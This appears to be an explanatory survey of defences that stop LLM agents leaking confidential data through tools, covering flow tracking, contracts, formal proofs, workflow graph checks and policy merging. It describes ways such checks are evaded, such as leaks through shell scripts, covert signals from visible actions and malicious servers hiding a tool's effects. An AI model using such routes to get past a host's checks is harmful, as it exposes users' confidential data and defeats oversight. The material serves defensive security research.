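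Errors in real manifests are correlated, because a manifest author who is careless about one source tends to be careless about others. Karunanithi had 15 language models write manifests for 114 real tools from four MCP servers. On average the manifests blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 sets had at least one opening. When the models also received the company's policy, six sets still had one. If the errors had been independent, practically every set would have had an opening.

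Twelve of the 15 models were small ones that run on local machines. The other three were recent Claude models, which did far better once they had the policy and made one such error in 279 decisions. That error left open a path that could leak data. An attacker would still have to find it, but a company that relies on generated manifests has good reason to test every confidential source.

A test should also cover every kind of sink. A test that tried only web requests found openings in about 30% of simulated sets of 200 tools, while one that also tried email and files found them in over 99%.

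### Legitimate work that tracking blocks

The context budget catches leaks that ChainCaps would otherwise miss. Without it, the share of attacks blocked fell by seven percentage points. But the budget also restricts everything the model writes after reading confidential data, even text the data did not influence. For example, an agent that has read a salary spreadsheet cannot then email a customer about a delivery.

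The 96–100% completion rates barely reflect this problem. ChainCaps blocked 45% of a harder set of legitimate tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%, but resetting is safe only if the host clears the model's context at the same time. Otherwise, the salaries could still be in the model's context while the proxy treated its next email as unrestricted.

Hiding data in variables, as Fides and CaMeL do, avoids some of this because the model never reads the restricted text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says that variables reduce unnecessary restrictions while keeping the guarantee, but concludes that the field still needs principled rules for relaxing labels safely.

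Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) argue in *APPA* that a label that can only become more restrictive will eventually leave an agent unable to act, and that reading more data can never undo this. *APPA* therefore proposes specific ways for the agent to continue. A person or program with the right authority can approve one exact call, which changes nothing for later calls. A trusted program can remove the sensitive parts of a text.

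The agent can also read the text in a temporary branch with its own label and return only an answer from a fixed list, which leaves the main agent's label unchanged. If an attacker wrote the text, the answer may be false, but it cannot contain a new instruction. In 1,320 test runs with APPA on, no attack succeeded, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks.

*PACE* is less restrictive from the start. Before each tool call, it compares the arguments with known values and traces any match back to its source. It also checks whether the user's request authorised the call's effects. In tests on eight benchmarks, it reduced agents' useful work by at most three percentage points, but the tests used a looser configuration than the one its proofs cover.

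The comparison detects copied text and some encodings of it, but misses paraphrases, translations and data split into pieces. In the salary workflow, PACE could miss the link between the spreadsheet and a sentence saying that engineers earn less than the market rate. ChainCaps would catch that sentence, but would also block the email about the delivery.

### What escapes tracking

An agent can reveal a secret without copying any of it. Suppose an agent reads a confidential plan and books an outside meeting room only if the plan includes layoffs. The booking contains nothing from the plan, but an outsider who knows the agent's habits can infer whether layoffs are planned. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such hidden flows. Preventing them would require forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything confidential. ChainCaps makes no claim about hidden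 flows.

Data can also move inside a tool, where the proxy cannot detect it. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. A check on the call's arguments would pass because the ledger is not among them. APPA handles this by adding the tool's declared sources to the label before the call runs. This works only if the declaration is true, and a malicious server could omit the ledger from its declaration.

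Command shells account for most of ChainCaps' remaining failures. An agent can write a script to a file and run it later, or pass data from one program to another in a single command. The proxy can inspect the command but not everything it does. Attempts to steal data through the shell still succeeded 8% of the time on average for the four models other than Qwen 3.5, and attacks that disguised code execution succeeded 5% of the time.

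Jiang and colleagues suggest treating the shell as a combination of many sinks and having the operating system inspect what the commands do. Without that inspection, a cautiously written manifest would have to mark every shell command as able to send data anywhere, and a coding agent would lose access to the shell as soon as it opened a confidential file.

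## Checking a workflow before it runs

A run-time check can stop a bad call only when the agent tries to make it, and by then the work may be half done. For example, if a host blocks the calendar agent's notification email, the agent may already have moved the meeting, and the attendees will turn up at the wrong time. Checking a workflow in advance can avoid this and can cover paths that no test has triggered. But no actual data exists yet, so the check must rely on what people know or promise about each tool.

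### A contract for each tool

In an assume-guarantee contract, a tool's guarantee holds whenever its assumption does. Suppose a company puts a `redact` tool in front of `send_email`:

| Tool | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| `redact` | The input is a spreadsheet in the company's format | The output contains no individual's salary |
| `send_email` | The message contains no individual's salary | The tool sends no individual's salary to an outsider |

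If the host passes the output of `redact` straight to `send_email`, the first tool's guarantee satisfies the second tool's assumption. Whoever supplies the spreadsheet still has to meet the assumption about its format. If a model that has read the original spreadsheet rewrites the text before `send_email` receives it, the guarantee no longer covers the email.

Albert Benveniste and colleagues give the general rule in *Contracts for System Design* (2018). Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the two assumptions, and let *G*₁ and *G*₂ be the full conditional promises, such as "if the input is in the right format, the output contains no salary". The pair keeps both promises under the weakest assumption *A* that satisfies

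*A* ∧ *G*₂ ⇒ *A*₁ and *A* ∧ *G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂.

Each tool's promise may help to establish what the other tool assumes, and *A* has to supply the rest.

This can go wrong if the assumptions are circular. Suppose `summarize` reads notes from a shared store and saves its summaries there. Its developer promises that the summaries contain no salaries if the notes contain none. The store's developer promises that the notes contain no salaries if the summaries contain none. Each promise seems to establish the other's assumption. But if someone had already put a salary in the store, both assumptions could be false, and the salary could circulate without either tool breaking its contract. The formula handles this case correctly by giving the assumption that at least one of the notes and the summaries contains no salaries, which is most of what the company hoped to prove.

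In the 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out when circular reasoning is sound. Each component has to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption has held. The store would then have to start without salaries, and no tool could produce the first one, because it would need to have received one already. This reasoning works for guarantees that something bad never happens, but not for guarantees that something good eventually will. Suppose an approval tool answers once a payment tool has reserved the money, and the payment tool reserves the money once it has the approval. Each can wait forever for the other without breaking its contract.

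*Lean4Agent* (2026) applies contracts of this kind to agents. It represents a workflow in the proof language Lean, with conditions that must hold before and after each step, and checks the specification under stated assumptions before deployment. After a run, a language model helps judge whether each step met its conditions and find which step caused a failure. The model's judgement is useful for debugging but is not a proof.

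### The premises of a verified workflow

Suppose somebody has proved that the contracts together imply the policy. To conclude that the running workflow is safe, and that this is the safety people wanted, six more things have to be true:

1. The policy says what people want.
2. The contracts cover every effect that matters to the policy.
3. Each tool meets its contract.
4. The check allows for every call that the host would let the model make.
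5. Every effect passes a checkpoint that can stop it.
6. The tools are still the ones that somebody checked.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, suggests that each stage of this process is fragile. A specification may misstate the intention, verification may use an inaccurate model of the system, and enforcement may block individual unsafe actions without making the whole task safe.

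### From possible losses to formal rules

Doshi and colleagues derive a policy with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding hazards in how components interact. For their calendar agent, the developer first lists everyone it affects, including attendees who never use it. The developer then asks what each person values and identifies a possible loss for each value. The user values privacy, so disclosure is a loss, and the attendees value timely news, so late notice is also a loss. Next, the developer finds the agent behaviour that could cause each loss and decides which losses are serious enough to prevent. Finally, the developer writes requirements and turns them into formal rules.

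The rules fall into four kinds. Some forbid a flow, such as private data going into an email. Some require one, such as a notice to each attendee after a change. Some allow routine actions without the user's confirmation, and others require confirmation for ambiguous actions.

Writing the rules down lets a developer find conflicts between them before the workflow runs. For example, Doshi and colleagues consider a cautious rule that forbids the agent from sending any email after it has listed the calendar's events. This rule conflicts with the required notice. An agent that lists the day's events, finds a clash and moves a meeting would then have to send emails that the rule forbids.

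Formal rules can also leave out part of the requirement. The calendar agent is supposed to tell attendees promptly about a change, but the formal rule requires only that it send each of them one email after the update, so an empty email would satisfy the rule.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which software translated a false step of arithmetic into a formal statement. The step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 45. The software made *x* a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never hold and the false statement became provable. A workflow policy can also hold only because its condition is never met. For example, "No confidential file reaches an outsider" is true of every run if nobody has labelled any file as confidential.

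Language models can draft formal rules, but someone still has to check that the rules mean what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser can search every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that put private data into an outside email. With the rules, it found no such sequence, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. This shows the approach is feasible, but only on a model of the system. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent, and they give no figures for attacks blocked or tasks completed. The search would also miss any leak that takes more steps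 than the chosen limit.

The rules also depend on labels, so Doshi and colleagues would require every MCP server to state its tools' capabilities, the confidentiality of their data and whether their outputs are trustworthy. Because required labels can be false, just as optional hints can, they suggest using trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels. They hope software will eventually be able to check some labels against the tool's code.

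### Facts about tools, and when more of them help

A tool's description may omit some of its effects, so *ToolGuardian* also gathers other evidence. It records the tool's system calls (requests to the operating system), runs the tool in a mock environment to observe its effects, and analyses the source code if available. It turns the results into facts such as `accesses_data(tool_016, database_records)` and applies rules written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language. One rule rejects any tool that can both read database records and send web requests.

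The developers tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools were variants of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions but had hidden behaviour, such as stealing data. Each row of the table adds a source of evidence to those above it. The F1 score combines the share of rejected tools that were malicious with the share of malicious tools that the system rejected.

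| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| System calls | 5 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Effects in a mock environment | 6 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Source code | 7 | 2 | 0.82 |

With descriptions alone, ToolGuardian judged half of the tools correctly, which is no better than chance. Observing the tools as they ran improved its results considerably. Adding source analysis caught one more malicious tool but also led ToolGuardian to reject two harmless ones. One of the harmless tools gives an agent control of a terminal, and its code can start other programs and capture the screen. These capabilities are alarming, but a terminal tool may have good reasons for them. The analysis could identify the capabilities, but the rules provided no good way to decide whether the tool should have them.

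A company more worried about malicious tools than about losing useful ones might still prefer the last row. With only 16 tools, the difference in scores amounts to three decisions. ToolGuardian also never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, whatever the evidence.

The same facts can be used to check combinations of tool calls. ToolGuardian classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, including eight multi-step workflows. Its developers designed the scenarios and the rules together, so this result mainly shows that the rules work as intended. A test of a version written in conventional code was more informative. That version also classified all 20 scenarios correctly, but when the developers removed its rules about combinations, it allowed four unsafe workflows while still classifying every individual call correctly.

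ToolGuardian applies one such rule when it refuses a database query followed by a GitHub update. The rule depends only on the order of the calls and the kinds of data and effect involved, so it would block the update even if the update contained nothing from the database, unless somebody had declared an exception. The developers acknowledge this sort of problem, writing that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

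### Proofs about a tool's code

A proof can cover every input to a tool, including those that testing misses. Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. The seL4 operating-system kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C code, but proving that it meets its specification took experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. A program called Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read all those lines.

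EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that took a few weeks and started from existing fuzz tests, which call a library at particular entry points. Claude proved that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory.

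Proofs are also becoming possible for x86 processors, which are harder to model but used in far more real systems. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers the behaviour of a Linux process running a complete x86 program.

These proofs help establish that tools meet their contracts, because a memory error can let an attacker take control of a tool, which may then no longer follow its contract. But proving that a tool never crashes does not prove that it keeps data private. Even a proof that `send_email` fully meets its contract would not make the salary workflow safe, because the leak requires only that the tool deliver the given text to the given recipients.

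The project also had fuzz tests in which programmers had already defined failure, so the researchers could turn the expected results into properties to prove. A company writing a workflow policy will usually lack comparable tests that define which emails may contain information derived from which files.

The project avoided another common weakness by working on compiled code. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a formal model written by a language model from reading a program is only an interpretation of that program. In one test, researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's implementation. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement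 with the code.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A more basic difficulty with tools on remote servers is that even if a supplier publishes a sound proof about a program, the customer can't easily tell whether the server is running that program.

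### Every path through a fixed workflow

A proof about the workflow shouldn't depend on the model choosing well, so it has to allow for any call that the host permits.

If a developer has defined the workflow as a fixed graph, software can examine every path through it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts the graph from code written with any of four common agent frameworks. To check whether a person must approve every sensitive action, the program deletes the approval steps from the graph and searches what remains, beginning at the workflow's starting point. If the search can still reach a sensitive tool, the agent could use that tool without approval.

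To check rules about order, the program first turns each rule into a finite automaton, which records how far a sequence of calls has progressed towards breaking the rule. It then explores every combination of a position in the graph and a state of the automaton. In tests, the program's checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps.

Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows. It found that 27% had structural defects, such as a draft email that never reached the sending step, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The researchers built these workflows as test cases, so the figures don't measure how common such mistakes are in real systems. The basic approval check only looks for an approval step somewhere in the graph, so a workflow with one on a single rarely used branch would pass. The program can also search every path, but this is optional.

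The program doesn't examine what the model writes, and Xavier and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences. In the salary workflow, it could prove that a person always approves the email but not that the person will notice the salary data. It would also prove little about an agent that is free to choose its next tool. Every tool in that agent's graph can follow every other, so any rule about order would fail unless the host enforced it.

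### Merging policies into the strictest set

For agents that choose tools freely, Schneider and colleagues check the set of tools instead of the order in which they are called. In their system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), every tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data may be, from public to restricted, and whether the tool can send data outside. The policy also lists security controls, permitted network zones and the longest session allowed. Before a session starts, DSCC merges the policies of the requested tools. It keeps the highest sensitivity, the strictest setting of each control, the shortest session limit and only the zones that every tool permits. It refuses the session if the merged policy is contradictory or would let sensitive data reach an outside party.

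Schneider and colleagues show that the merged policy is monotonic: adding a tool can never relax it, so a forbidden combination stays forbidden. This is because adding a number to a list can't lower the list's maximum, and adding a set to an intersection can't enlarge the intersection, as with ChainCaps budgets.

However, rules that never become looser may still not be strict enough. For example, adding a web client leaves every existing rule in force but gives the agent a new way to send data out. Schneider and colleagues suggest that because the existing rules still hold, a reviewer can consider just what the new tool contributes instead of auditing the whole set again. That is true only if the tool policies already describe every danger the new tool could create in combination with the others.

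DSCC always merges the full set, and it must, because tools can be incompatible as a group even when every pair is compatible. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two of them share a zone, but no zone allows all three.

The researchers applied DSCC to 32 tools with 16 different policies. In clearance mode, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. In taint mode, a tool with a lower clearance may take part, but its output keeps the higher sensitivity.

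| Mode | Pairs of policies refused | Sets of three refused |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Taint | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages describe the researchers' catalogue of tools. They don't measure how many attacks DSCC would stop or how much useful work it would prevent, though the catalogue gives some idea of the latter. In taint mode, the 12 internal policies can all be used together, and so can three that handle public data and send it out. The email policy still can't be combined with any other. DSCC would refuse the salary workflow, but it would also refuse any session in which an agent reads a file and sends an email, whatever the file contains.

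Schneider and colleagues think it is better to block too much than too little, because a company can notice over-blocking and refine a policy but can't undo a leak. DSCC reports which tool's policy caused a refusal, which makes the policy easier to refine. But a company that has to relax its policies to get ordinary work done may relax them too far.

DSCC's second phase works during the session. It looks up the sensitivity of each resource the agent opens and keeps track of the highest level so far. In one demonstration, an agent reads product prices and then salary records. DSCC then blocks an upload to the cloud and ends the session. But the catalogue's policies would have prevented that session from starting, because it combines a tool for confidential databases with one that sends data out. The second phase seems more useful when a tool opens something more sensitive than its policy declares.

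### Bypassed checkpoints and changed tools

Even a correct rule can't stop an action that never reaches the software enforcing it. Doshi and colleagues therefore want a program outside the agent to intercept every tool call. This program would still miss web searches that a model provider runs on its own servers, and anything a tool does internally after its call has been allowed. A company can reduce unchecked actions by blocking all network traffic that doesn't go through the program, and by keeping passwords and keys where the agent can't read them.

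A check also goes out of date when a tool changes. Under contract theory, a new version can safely replace the old one if its contract adds no assumptions and keeps all the old guarantees. For example, if a summariser's old contract guarantees that texts stay local, a new version that stores copies on an outside server would not meet this condition, even if its name, description and schema stayed the same.

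Xavier and colleagues suggest running their checks automatically whenever a developer changes a workflow, in a build system that the developer can't alter. The checks take less than a second, so they add almost no delay. They warn that the guarantees may no longer hold if a framework changes the graph during a run, for instance by adding an agent. The options are then to check the graph again or to forbid such changes.

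Third-party tools are harder to check. A host can store a fingerprint of each tool definition and stop if the definition changes, but the operator of a remote server can change the tool's code without changing its definition. Changes are easier to detect in a program on the company's own machine, because a fingerprint can cover the compiled code. A proof about that code would need to be checked again after each update.

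Someone also has to maintain the policies. Schneider and colleagues propose that each tool's developer, who knows the tool best, write its policy. But developers tend to prefer permissive policies that let their tools run smoothly, so a central security team would set minimum requirements and audit the policies.

### Dividing the work between isolated agents

Isolation makes some of these proofs unnecessary by giving no agent a dangerous combination of tools. In Spera's terms, no agent's capabilities would include a minimal unsafe set. For the salary task, one agent could read the spreadsheet and write the summary but have no way to send it, while another could send email but have no access to files. A company might use DSCC's permitted combinations to help decide where to divide its tools.

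The two agents can still leak the salaries together if the first can send the second any text, and a test of their pooled capabilities would show this. The designer has to restrict the messages between them. A person might approve each one, or the first agent might be able to send only messages from a fixed list, such as "the report is ready".

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* argues that an agent should not treat another agent's message as a trusted instruction. It also warns that one agent can save malicious text in shared memory and another can act on it much later. Isolated agents therefore need separate memories as well as separate tools.

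Schneider and colleagues propose a related approach, in which a company splits a long workflow into short segments and merges the policies for each one separately. This is safe only if each segment starts at the sensitivity level of the data it inherits. DSCC has an optional setting for this, but it defaults to public. If nobody changed the default, one segment could produce the salary summary and the next could email it as public text.

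Isolation makes a workflow less flexible and somewhat less convenient. An email agent that receives only "the report is ready" can't answer a question about the report. If a person has to approve each text instead, that brings back some of the interruptions the company hoped to avoid. The company also has more agents, logins and handovers to maintain. Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy and usefulness in return for guarantees. They recommend agents with narrow tasks, partly because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

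This restriction probably reduces usefulness only slightly when the work already divides this way, as it does for a payroll department that never writes to outsiders. It reduces usefulness much more for a personal assistant, which people want because it can read their files and email and write to anyone on their behalf.
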